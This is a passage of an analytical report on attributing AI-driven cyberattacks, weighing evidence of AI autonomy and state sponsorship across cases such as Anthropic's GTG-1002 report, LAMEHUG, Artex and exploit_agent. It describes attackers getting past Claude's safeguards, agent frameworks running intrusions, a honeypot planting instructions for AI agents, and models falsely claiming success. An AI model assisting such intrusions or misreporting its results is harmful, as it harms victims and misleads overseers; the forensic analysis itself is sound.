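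The critics are right that Anthropic had an interest in the story. It sells Claude, so it had a commercial reason to make AI look powerful, and its report ends by advising security teams to use AI for defense. Graham also used the campaign to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, so the company had a policy reason to name China. But the report admits that attackers got past Claude's safeguards and that the model made things up, and Graham told Congress that detection took up to two weeks. A company that wanted only to advertise would have left these out. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to discount the superlatives and treat the percentage with care, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the intrusions happened, particularly after an employee described them under oath.

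### How firmly Anthropic named China

The full report states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation. The blog post published the same day says that Anthropic assesses this "with high confidence." That phrase was apparently in the post from the start, since the edit notes list only an added link and the corrected request rate, and Fortune (2025) was already quoting it on November 14. A careful reader should use the blog post's more cautious wording.

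In December Graham repeated "high confidence" but described the group as sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, and elsewhere as "affiliated" with it. Affiliation is a weaker claim, since a group can have ties to a party without taking its orders or its money. By September 2026 Anthropic was calling the case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign," in a passage that doesn't mention China. It gave no reason for the change. The same report uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general, so the new wording may reflect house style rather than lower confidence. Still, a government that wanted to cite the attribution in a formal complaint would have to ask which wording the company stands by. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* is more cautious and describes "a likely China nexus espionage actor," but it restates Anthropic's findings and doesn't independently confirm them.

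The November report names China without giving reasons. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* quotes an exchange in which Claude, asked whether the report contained any evidence of Chinese state sponsorship, answered that it contained none. Anthropic's staff gave reasons elsewhere. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored actors and that its targets fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He also cited the group's working hours and a pause on a Chinese holiday, and said there was more evidence he could not reveal. Graham's testimony in December gave similar reasons, with more emphasis on the network that hid the group's traffic. Anthropic has therefore explained its attribution, but outsiders still can't test it.

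The overlap in infrastructure is potentially the best of this evidence, but the public knows nothing specific about it. How well the targets match the ministry's goals is hard to judge while the targets remain unnamed, because many intelligence services would want access to technology companies and government agencies. The working hours fit China, but also Singapore, Malaysia, the Philippines and Western Australia, which share its time zone.

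Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday, and it is hard to identify from the dates. China's official calendar for 2025 had no public holiday between early June and October 1. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attacks, and its response took about ten more days, so the known activity falls almost entirely in September. The accounts may have been active before or after that, or the investigators may have meant a commemorative date. Anthropic could easily clarify which holiday it was.

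Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt. She told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have been wiser to build its own system than to use a closely monitored American one, and suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But the group tried hard to hide, which counts against that suggestion. A simpler explanation is that Claude was better at the job than the alternatives, as Graham argued. *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (Uren, 2025) argues that AI's speed and scale benefit attackers who care more about "hacking everything" than about going unnoticed.

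### What governments said

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated the attribution to China in a letter inviting Anthropic's chief executive to testify. The letter adds no evidence, because its account of the campaign cites only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article. The committee's press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), is at least careful about autonomy, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its headline.

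Representative Seth Magaziner was less careful at the hearing, which took place within five weeks of Anthropic's assessment. He said that the Chinese government had launched an AI-powered cyberattack "against our country." Anthropic had blamed a state-sponsored group rather than the government itself, and Graham's written testimony described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic had not publicly identified any victim.

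It is unclear whether any government agency has confirmed the attribution from its own evidence. When Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility the Department of Homeland Security and CISA had into such misuse, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Anthropic coordinated with authorities, and intelligence agencies often keep their conclusions secret, so public silence would not mean they disagreed.

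China rejected the accusation on November 14. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). He didn't address any details of the campaign, but his complaint about evidence was fair as a comment on the published report, which named China without saying why. Anthropic could have weakened the complaint by including in the report the reasons that Klein gave to a reporter.

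### Testing the case against the Beijing line

The Beijing line rules out AI systems able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously. Testing the campaign against that line means establishing whether an AI system carried out the attacks, whether it acted autonomously and how much harm they caused.

There is strong evidence that an AI system executed cyberattacks. Anthropic could observe Claude's actions directly, and even the harshest critics mostly disputed how important those actions were rather than whether they happened. The evidence would be stronger if an independent expert had examined the logs.

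It is doubtful that Claude acted autonomously. If autonomy means that no person approves the decisive steps, it did not, because people approved all of them. Klein said that the campaign was "not fully automatic or fully agentic." If the red line instead concerns what a system is able to do, the approvals are weaker evidence, because the attackers may have added some that Claude didn't need. But Graham testified that the attack "fundamentally required" a human at several points, and Anthropic described Claude's fabrications as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The campaign is therefore better evidence that Claude could work alone between decisions than that it could have run the whole attack, though later models may be different.

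The largest gap in Anthropic's evidence is harm. Anthropic published no figure for losses, named no victim and reported no interrupted service. The theft of tens of thousands of internal records could cost a company a great deal, or little beyond an investigation and password resets.

The Beijing red line limits what AI systems are able to do, so the attribution to China would matter only under a red line on how AI is used. In that case, the attribution would rest on evidence that China has not seen.

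The case therefore does not establish a breach of the Beijing line. It would come much closer to establishing a breach of a plain ban on AI systems breaking into computers, because a handful of confirmed intrusions would be enough, without calculating a percentage. Under the Beijing wording, the victims, whom Anthropic notified in 2025, could do the most to strengthen the case because they should by now have a reasonable idea of what the intrusions cost.

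## Establishing the AI's role without the developer's logs

In the GTG-1002 case, one company held a record of almost everything Claude did. Many attackers leave no such record. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, or divide the work among several companies' models so that each company sees only a part. Investigators then have to infer the AI's role from the malware, the attackers' servers and the traces in the victim's network.

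### Who holds the record

| How the attackers run the model | Who receives the prompts | What an investigator might obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's own service | The developer | Accounts, prompts, outputs and times |
| As an open-weight model on a hosting service | The hosting service | Access keys and times; prompts only if the service keeps them |
| As an open-weight model on their own machines | Nobody else | Files from a seized or exposed server |
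| Through several providers at once | Each provider, in part | Fragments from each company; the full record only from the attackers' server |

When an operation uses an open-weight model, the developer also cannot notice strange prompts, close accounts or warn victims, so the operation is more likely to go undetected.

Open weights do give investigators one advantage. If they recover the attackers' prompts, they can download the same model, run the prompts again and compare the results with the commands in the victim's records. Another government can repeat the test without trusting anyone's logs. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single run proves little, but a close match over many runs would be good evidence.

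### Malware that calls a model: LAMEHUG

CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, reported an early example in July 2025. Attackers posing as a ministry official had emailed a program called LAMEHUG to government bodies. On a victim's computer, the program used the hosting service Hugging Face to send written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model returned commands, which the program ran to survey the computer and gather documents. CERT-UA linked the operation with moderate confidence to APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Google named APT28 without that qualification in its November 2025 report on AI misuse, but it had tracked the malware itself and may have had other evidence.

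It is unusually easy to check that LAMEHUG was built to use AI, because the program contains its instructions to the model and anyone with a copy can read them. The instructions also show that the model's role was small. The attackers had already decided what to collect, and the model only turned their requests into commands that a competent programmer could have written. But no person approved the specific commands before they ran, so LAMEHUG could count as an autonomous attacker under a loosely worded red line, even though it was closer to an ordinary program.

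Malware that can call a model may never have done so on the victim's machine, perhaps because its access key had expired. Network records can show that the machine contacted the hosting service, Hugging Face, but encryption normally hides what it sent. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found more than 250 Hugging Face access keys in samples of LAMEHUG, and the attackers may have stolen them. If so, the hosting service's records could lead investigators to the wrong people.

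A malware sample may not come from an attack. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it described as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their prototype. An accuser therefore needs to show that the malware ran on a real victim's computer.

Investigators can also miss AI that attackers did use. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Kaspersky investigated at educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers kept the model on their own command server, where it planned each step. The program on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received. Someone who examined only that program would have found no sign of a model.

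### Exposed servers: the Hong Kong campaign

If the model runs on the attackers' side, the best evidence is there too, and investigators usually see it only when the attackers are careless. Hunt.io, a company that maps attackers' infrastructure, found such a case in June 2026 and described it in *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026). Its researchers followed the digital fingerprint of known command servers to 13 machines in Hong Kong. On one of them, any visitor could see 2,431 files, including stolen source code, attack scripts, notes in Simplified Chinese and hundreds of files of model output.

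The logs covered June 8 to 12. According to Hunt.io, Claude Code ran commands and kept the work going across sessions, while DeepSeek-v4-pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did the reasoning. The recovered files show the two systems helping to survey targets, rework exploits that had failed and build fake login pages. This is good evidence that AI took part in the operation, but much weaker evidence of how much of it AI ran. Test entries in a Thai government database indicated that someone had worked there by hand, and inconsistent folder names suggested several operators working separately. Hunt.io didn't estimate the AI's share.

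The two tools also need careful description, because Claude Code is a program on the user's own computer, and users can connect it to another company's model. If these operators did that, Claude may never have received a prompt, and Anthropic might have had almost nothing in its logs. The attackers would then have used an Anthropic product but not Anthropic's model, which would matter if the red line were defined by a model's capabilities.

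Hunt.io judged the language, the servers and the targets "consistent with China-based threat actor activity" but declined to name a group. Later summaries were less careful. Within days, Paganini (2026), in *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign*, had dropped "suspected" from the headline and attributed the attacks to "Chinese actors." The security company Deepwatch labeled its summary "Chinese State-Sponsored." In September, Hunt.io became more cautious. Its *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) attributed the first campaign to "a Chinese-speaking operator," which specifies the operator's language but not its location or any government link.

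Nothing in the original report shows that a state directed, controlled or paid for the campaign. Hunt.io argued that some of the targets fit Chinese intelligence priorities, but the same operators also attacked financial companies, which would interest criminals as well. The later summaries repeat the same evidence in increasingly strong words, so a government that cited them as additional confirmation would be counting that evidence more than once. The original report also needs a close reading, because its key findings list government systems in Taiwan among those under active attack, while its detailed account describes break-ins at two Taiwanese companies.

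Files on an exposed server can also lead investigators to link unrelated machines. Three of the Hong Kong servers shared a security certificate, but it was the default for a piece of free software, so any two users of that software would have the same one. The servers also had the same login key, which was better evidence of a common operator, and all three replaced the certificate in the same two days in June, which strengthened the link.

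Configuration files are weaker evidence than logs because they show how someone set up a tool, not what the tool did. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined an exposed server whose operator had configured several Chinese models and four AI coding tools. The operator reached the two Western tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, through an outside proxy service that made the traffic harder to trace. Unit 42 recovered no Codex chat logs from the server. The settings show that the operator had prepared Codex for use, but they cannot show whether the operator used it in an attack. Even if the developers helped an investigator, their logs might lead to the proxy's accounts instead of the operator's.

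### Transcripts and timing: Vapor Panda

The security company CrowdStrike obtained more revealing files from a similar lapse. *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that CrowdStrike has followed since 2021 and lists as state-sponsored in its profile, *Vapor Panda*. Over 11 days from October 17, 2026, the group used an agentic framework called Artex against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The server controlling the agents intermittently exposed its files, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work. CrowdStrike published its findings on October 29, a day or two after that period ended, while Anthropic took about two months to publish its account of GTG-1002.

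In the transcripts described in *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026), the operator's orders appeared in Chinese under a label meaning "human instruction," with times in China Standard Time. The operator told the agents, among other things, to extract administrators' passwords and to look for machines without CrowdStrike's security software. The agents worked out how to carry out the orders, shared what they learned and tried another route when one failed. In a single intrusion, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process.

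The transcripts provide nearly the full list of human decisions that an accuser would need to settle how autonomously the AI acted. They are evidence against full autonomy, because a person chose the targets and stepped in at important points. If the red line covered only attacks without human approval, an accused government could cite CrowdStrike's evidence in its own defense.

The extent of the damage is less clear than the number of targets. Zorz reports that CrowdStrike confirmed the attackers were active inside nine organizations, less than 5 percent of the 200 or more targets, and saw password-guessing attempts against at least 12 more. Trent cites comments to the press that about 70 percent of the targets showed "confirmed or moderate-confidence evidence of intrusion," which would be at least 140. The larger figure may rest on the agents' own accounts of their success, and Claude's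 false claims in the GTG-1002 case are a good reason to check such accounts. The news site Bot Mutiny noted in *CrowdStrike* (2026) that neither CrowdStrike's report nor early coverage of it cited confirmation from a victim or a government.

Trent also reports that the agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a past ceiling of around 40 for a person at a keyboard. Matching that rate by hand would take nearly 40 people, so one person could not have typed them all. But an ordinary script can issue thousands of commands an hour without any AI. Trent gives a second rate, with requests arriving as often as every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. The two rates are compatible if each request led to four or five commands, or if they describe different parts of the campaign, but an accuser would need to explain which.

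A change of speed within one intrusion is often more informative than the speed itself. In Kaspersky's case, the attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then were inactive for two weeks. After they installed the program that carried out the model's instructions, it surveyed the machine and secured lasting access within two minutes. Since the victim and probably the attackers were the same throughout, the contrast suggests that something new had taken over, though it could have been a script or a better-prepared colleague rather than the model.

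Timing evidence also depends on the attackers being in a hurry. Attackers who use Artex give up stealth for speed, according to Joe Lin, who runs a company that develops offensive cyber tools (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). A patient intelligence service could slow its AI agents to a human pace and lose only time. Constantin also reports that American officials thought AI had "most likely" allowed several intrusions into government networks in quick succession. That is a reasonable inference from the speed of the intrusions, and the officials were right to hedge it.

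### What the tool says about its user

Artex shows how little a tool can reveal about the people using it. A Chinese engineer published it in July 2026, saying it was for authorized security testing, and withdrew it on October 8 after attackers had misused it. Vapor Panda's campaign still began nine days later. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs had sorted samples of Artex into 11 families of modified copies, some under other names.

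On October 7, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described a campaign that used Artex, by an actor CrowdStrike could not identify. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) calls the attacks on South Korean financial institutions financially motivated, but it also covers use of the tool by spies. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, likewise reports heavy use by both criminals and nation-states. An accuser therefore cannot treat the presence of Artex as a sign of state involvement.

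The choice of model reveals little more. Artex has no model of its own and works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and several others. The FBI found that attackers most often chose DeepSeek's models, which were capable, fairly cheap and would apparently assist with anything described as security testing. Those qualities would appeal to criminals in any country. Vapor Panda used DeepSeek for most of its work, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify even with the transcripts. When investigators can't tell which company supplied a model, they don't know whom to ask for the missing logs.

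An Artex control panel found on the internet may not belong to an attacker. ThreatRoundup reported in *FBI* (2026) that internet scans between June and late November had found 8,427 exposed panels, including those of researchers and professional testers. More than one party may also have controlled some of the panels. According to YAC News, one ready-made copy of Artex contained a hidden backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. People had downloaded that copy about 9,000 times, and in early November it was running on 62 machines visible from the internet. There was no public report of anyone using the backdoor. Still, a state accused based on files from such a machine could argue that someone else had planted them, and the accuser would need evidence from the victims to respond.

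### Characteristic errors

Models leave traces in the code they write. In May 2026 Google's researchers examined an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, and concluded that AI had probably helped to write it. According to Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit*, the signs were step-by-step explanations in the code, like those in a tutorial, and a severity score that no standards body had issued for the flaw. An experienced attacker has little reason to add either. The article treats AI authorship as confirmed, while Cybersecurity Help's *AI-generated zero-day exploit targeted 2FA in open-source admin tool* more cautiously calls it "likely."

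Such errors are evidence of who wrote the code, but they don't establish who ran the attack. A person can ask a chatbot for a script, leave its comments in and then carry out every step of the attack by hand. As more programmers come to rely on AI, its style in malware will become weaker evidence. Attackers can also delete the comments, or add some to make human work look automated. A state with a skilled hacking team might add them so that it could blame a runaway agent.

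Mistakes made during an attack are better evidence, because the record shows how the attacker responded. PCrisk's *AI Agents Are Now Running Cyberattacks Unsupervised* describes JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig called the first ransomware operation driven entirely by AI. When a login attempt failed, the attacker fixed the problem in about half a minute, and the code it generated included comments explaining its reasoning. A skilled person who expected the failure could respond as quickly, and a conventional script may have a fallback ready. Investigators should therefore look for a long series of quick corrections to problems that a script's author could not have foreseen, which would be much harder to explain without AI.

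### How reliably investigators can tell

Investigators seldom learn whether they were right about an attack, so it is hard to know how often these signs mislead them. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tried to measure AI attacks directly. They set up a honeypot, a fake server meant to attract attackers, and hid instructions in its text that a language model might obey but an ordinary program would ignore. They also measured how quickly the attacker replied, because a person who chose to follow the instructions would take longer than a model to read them and type a response.

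In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one in a million. The test provokes behavior that a script would hardly ever produce by chance. But the study cannot give an error rate because the researchers did not know who was behind the attempts. The test would have missed an agent designed to ignore stray instructions. With so few detections among so many attempts, a handful of mistakes would also substantially change the estimated share of agents. The experiment began in 2024, when agents were far less capable and less common, so its count is weak evidence about attacks in late 2026.

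No public study appears to measure how well investigators can tell AI-run intrusions from human ones under realistic conditions. Researchers could measure this by staging break-ins on a test network, some by people, some by scripts and some by AI agents, and giving analysts only the victims' records. Some of the agents should work slowly and some of the people should use AI-written code, since those cases are the most likely to fool an analyst. Until someone does this, "high confidence" that AI ran an attack reflects the analyst's judgment rather than a known accuracy rate.

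### Autonomy without a state: exploit_agent

Google's November 2026 report of a fully automated attack is still the strongest public claim of autonomy. The attackers' system, which Google's researchers named exploit_agent, combined commercial frontier models with models the attackers ran themselves, so no single developer could have held the full record. Investigators instead had the attackers' code and a server where the attackers had collected victims' data.

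Code can be very good evidence of autonomy because it shows whether a system ever needed to wait for a person, while a transcript shows only whether someone stepped in on one occasion. As Otto describes it, exploit_agent ran continuously and went from each new security fix to an attack automatically, which supports the Google Threat Intelligence Group's conclusion that no human was involved. People still built the system and gave it access to models, and somebody presumably set the range of targets. If a red line counts those choices as human control, the attack might fall outside it. If autonomy instead means that no person approved the decisive steps, which is the more natural reading, the evidence that this element of the red line was breached is about as good as outsiders can hope to get.

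The evidence about who was responsible is poor by comparison. Google named no group or state, and the Russian-language comments it relied on are weak evidence for naming one. One comment, in a configuration file, was an instruction to enter the access keys there and not in a chat. That sounds like advice from an AI coding assistant to its user. If so, it shows mainly that someone had been typing to the assistant in Russian or had asked it to answer in Russian. The victims' data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites, which many kinds of attacker might want. Investigators also found a script that removed other hackers' tools from compromised sites. Criminals competing for the same machines have an obvious use for such a script, but a spy might also want to remove a rival's tools.

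The proof of autonomy was much better than the proof of who was responsible, probably because people leave clues to their identity when they intervene, and a system that runs without them needs little intervention. In the Vapor Panda case, many of the clues to the operators came from the moments when a person intervened, in Chinese and on Chinese time. Kaspersky likewise noticed that its attackers mostly restarted their server during business hours. An autonomous system's activity isn't tied to business hours, and any patterns in its commands may come from a model that thousands of others use.

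A red line that covers only fully autonomous attacks would therefore be limited to the cases where it is hardest to enforce against a state. An accuser could prove beyond serious doubt that an AI system had attacked a hospital on its own, yet have only a language as evidence of who sent it. To learn more, investigators would have to look beyond the attack to the people who built, paid for and started the system.

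## Naming the state behind the operators

Investigators usually try to trace an attack from the machines that carried it out to the people who used them, then to the organization those people worked for, and finally to the government, if any, that the organization acted for. Each step needs its own evidence, and the last is partly a legal question.

### From a machine to a government

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), the classic account of this work, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argue that investigators reduce uncertainty gradually, rather than simply solving a case or failing depending on the technical traces. They do so at three levels: tactical (how the attack worked), operational (what kind of operation it belonged to), and strategic (who was responsible and why). Rid and Buchanan conclude that attribution "is what states make of it," because governments decide how much effort to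 put into a case and how much doubt to accept. A government can accept more doubt when it is only sending a protest note than when it is planning a military response.

Herbert Lin of Stanford University later distinguished between the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible. Splitting the responsible party into an organization and a state is useful because the evidence for the two is very different.

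| Link | What investigators ask | Common evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers and accounts ran the attack? | Network addresses; server rentals; account records | Attackers work through other people's machines and accounts |
| Person | Who controlled them? | Online aliases; language; working hours; careless logins | Several people can share an alias, and anyone can plant a few words of a language |
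| Organization | Whom did that person work for? | Overlap with a known group's servers and methods; employment records; leaks | Groups share tools, and employees hack for themselves after hours |
| State | Did a government order or control the work? | Intercepted orders; contracts; informants; the choice of targets | A government can benefit from an attack it never ordered |

Each step from person to organization to state adds doubt. An analyst who is 90 percent sure of the person, 90 percent sure of the organization given the person, and 90 percent sure of the state given the organization should be only 73 percent sure of all three.

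Analysts often name the state without identifying any of the operators. They may recognize the work of a group that governments have already tied to an intelligence service. This is a reasonable shortcut, but if the earlier attribution was wrong, the new one will be wrong too.

### What a confidence level means

In *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence defined three levels of confidence for attributing cyber operations. Confidence is high when the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. It is moderate when the evidence is clear and convincing and only circumstantial evidence supports the alternatives, and low when more than half of the evidence points one way but significant gaps remain.

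These levels describe the evidence and are not measured probabilities. No public record appears to exist of how often "high confidence" attributions turn out to be right. Companies don't have to follow the American definitions, so one company may rate as "high" what another would rate as "moderate."

A reader also needs to know which link the confidence level applies to. When Ukraine's CERT-UA linked the LAMEHUG malware to APT28 with moderate confidence, that level applied to the link between the malware and the group. Several governments had linked APT28 to Russian military intelligence years earlier, and a reader might reasonably be more confident of that link than of the first.

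### When the law treats hackers as the state

The usual legal test comes from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 4, the actions of a state's organs count as the state's own. If the operators are officers of a military or intelligence unit, the accuser needs to prove only that they belonged to the unit and were acting in that capacity. It doesn't have to show that they were ordered to act, and under Article 7 the state is responsible even if they exceeded their instructions.

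Article 8 covers people outside the government. Their conduct counts as the state's if they acted "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state when they did it. The International Court of Justice had already set a demanding standard for control in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, but the court declined to hold it responsible for their abuses because the evidence didn't show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007. An accuser must therefore show that the state controlled the particular attack, not just that it had a close relationship with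 the attackers.

Contractors sometimes meet this test. A ministry that tells a company to break into a named water utility has given an instruction. But many contractors work with less direction. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, alleging that it sometimes broke into computers at the request of Chinese security agencies and sometimes did so on its own initiative, then tried to sell the agencies the data. Only the requested intrusions clearly satisfy Article 8, yet a victim would probably see the same tools and people in both. Buying the data afterwards would hardly make the intrusion the state's own, because Article 11 requires a state to acknowledge and adopt the conduct, and a state that buys the data secretly has not acknowledged it.

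Hackers whom a government merely tolerates fall even further short of the standard. A government that leaves criminals alone as long as they attack foreigners has not instructed them to do anything, though it may be failing in a duty to stop them.

Security companies call a group state-sponsored if a state directs it, controls it or pays for it, but in the *Nicaragua* case paying was not enough to make the state legally responsible for the group's acts. A company can therefore be right that a group is state-sponsored even if the state is not legally responsible for a given attack. A red-line agreement could close much of this gap, because Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility lets states agree on special rules of their own. The agreement could make each party responsible for any hacking by people it pays to hack. Payment is usually easier to prove than control over a single operation,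 although payment records are also hard to obtain.

### GTG-20006 and Russian intelligence

Anthropic's September 2026 report links GTG-20006, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after each detection, to Russian state espionage. The report bases this on the group's targets, its methods, and the fit with public reporting that links it to Midnight Blizzard. That is Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

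The targets are good evidence of whose interests the group served. It went after more than 20 organizations, mostly ministries, embassies, defense bodies and arms companies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the WhatsApp conversations of former senior Ukrainian officials. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built and who supplied the parts. An extortionist would get little from such work, and Anthropic mentions no ransom demand. A few targets are weaker evidence. For example, the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals would want those records, though spies collect them too.

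The choice of targets cannot show which Russian organization employed the operators, because military intelligence, the SVR and a private contractor selling to either would all want Ukrainian drone designs. The evidence about individual operators is also thin, consisting of one Russian speaker with the alias "JackPoterz." The link to the SVR therefore depends mainly on the operators' methods and on the earlier public reporting.

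How much that reporting adds depends on the order in which Anthropic did its work, which the company doesn't explain. If its analysts found the servers and phishing pages in their own logs and only later noticed that they matched what others had published about Midnight Blizzard, the two findings are largely independent, because a developer and a security company see different parts of an operation. If the analysts instead searched their logs for indicators that others had already published, the name comes entirely from the earlier work, and the two findings amount to one attribution. The logs would still be new evidence about what the operators wanted.

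Anthropic also gives no confidence level, and "consistent with" is a weak phrase because evidence can be consistent with several explanations. The case supports a finding that the group spied in Russia's interest, and makes it likely that the group was working for the Russian state. An accuser who wanted to name the SVR would need to know what evidence Microsoft and the governments based their attributions on. If that evidence showed that the operators were SVR officers, the legal step would be easy, because the SVR is an organ of the Russian state.

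### GTG-10007 and the students in Changsha

Anthropic knew much more about the people behind GTG-10007, but much less about any government behind them. It placed the Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha, in Hunan province, and identified two of them as undergraduates at a university there. One had interned at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin.

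The operators' AI agents ran several programs at once. Some looked for unknown flaws in security products, and others surveyed foreign governments' networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including American military documents and contract postings, and a related system turned it into summaries styled like intelligence reports. Anthropic describes this collection as aligned with state intelligence priorities. Yet whenever people took over from the automation and moved through a network by hand, the victim was in China. The report also says that the group retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency, presumably through the automated workflows.

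A match between an operation's targets and a state's priorities is weak evidence of that state's involvement. A student who hopes to work for a company that sells to the Chinese government has reason to study what that government wants to know, and so does a freelancer with exploits to sell. The reasoning can also become circular. Much of what outside analysts believe about China's intelligence priorities comes from the targets of earlier campaigns they attributed to China. If they made those attributions partly because the targets seemed to fit, each new match is weaker evidence than it appears.

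The Chinese victims make it less likely that Chinese foreign intelligence ordered the operation, since Beijing has easier ways to get data from a Chinese retailer. They would fit students practicing or ordinary theft. Chinese authorities also run exercises in which teams attack Chinese organizations' live networks with permission, but an exercise shouldn't need to copy hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data.

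Anthropic calls the campaign espionage but names no sponsor, and its evidence doesn't satisfy Article 8 because it shows no instruction from anyone. The best lead is probably the portal where the agents delivered their summaries. If only the students read them, the students were acting on their own initiative, whether out of interest or to get hired. If an official logged in every morning, the case for attributing the campaign to a state would be much stronger.

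Retellings have already simplified Anthropic's report. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says two undergraduates ran the exploit work, but the report describes multiple operators, two of whom were undergraduates. The difference matters because the other operators might have had employers.

### Clues that AI has weakened

Anthropic no longer considers sophistication a reliable sign that a state is behind an operation, and Google has given a similar warning, as Townsend reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, found in 2025 that attackers had become harder to track.

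GTG-50029 was, according to Anthropic, one French-speaking hacktivist. In the spring of 2026 this actor attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The actor used a previously undocumented way to take over WordPress websites, hid code in one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back, and built a search engine that exposed supporters of a political movement by name. A few years ago, many analysts would have suspected a foreign government of running an operation like this to interfere in politics.

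Hacking skill is now weak evidence of who is funding an operation, but some kinds of sophistication still point to a state. An attack that depends on a recruited employee, or on tampering with equipment during shipping, requires resources that no language model provides.

Distinctive tools also helped investigators identify operators, since a group that wrote its own malware tended to reuse it. But GTG-50029 and GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, both used PentAGI, an agentic framework that anyone can download. Artex, the framework in the Vapor Panda case, has spread in the same way. Custom tools are also becoming harder to recognize because agents like GTG-20006's keep rewriting their malware, so investigators may struggle to connect one version with the next.

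Stolen API keys can make the developer's own logs point to the wrong party. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a model, with the use charged to that customer. GTG-50029 found keys that other people had exposed by accident, and ran for a month entirely on them. Its software switched between keys so that its requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. At first sight, the logs would have shown innocent companies attacking political parties. A state could frame a rival by using keys stolen from the rival's defense contractor.

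A stolen key only partly disguises an attacker. The key's owner can tell the developer which addresses its own software connects from and at what hours, which makes any other use of the key suspect. The key also doesn't hide the attacker's requests. Anthropic still concluded that one French speaker was behind the campaign, though it doesn't describe how it reached that conclusion.

### Clues that AI may strengthen

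The 2018 American guide credits almost all successful attributions to mistakes by the attackers. Working with an AI model gives attackers new ways to make mistakes, because they have to explain the task to get useful help, and people who use the same account for months tend to reveal more than the task. The influence operators who had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports gave OpenAI direct evidence about their organization, which is normally the hardest thing to learn without a spy. GTG-10007 kept target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions in files that its agents read at the start of each session. Such files may show who set the goals, which an investigator could rarely learn from a victim's network.

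Operators still make older kinds of careless mistakes. One French-speaking affiliate of the ShinyHunters crime group, whom Anthropic also tracked, exposed the address of a server used to stage attacks and the access codes of several messaging bots.

Operators who know a developer is watching could also lie to the model. Planting one foreign phrase is easy, but keeping up a false employer, a false native language and false office hours through thousands of requests takes more work, and one slip can give the operator away. A model could help maintain the deception, though, so investigators should give more weight to details that the operators had no reason to think anyone would read.

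### Olympic Destroyer: evidence planted to mislead

The most instructive false flag is an earlier attack, on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony on February 9, malware knocked out the Games' Wi-Fi and official website, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Security companies soon found similarities between the malware and tools used by North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups.

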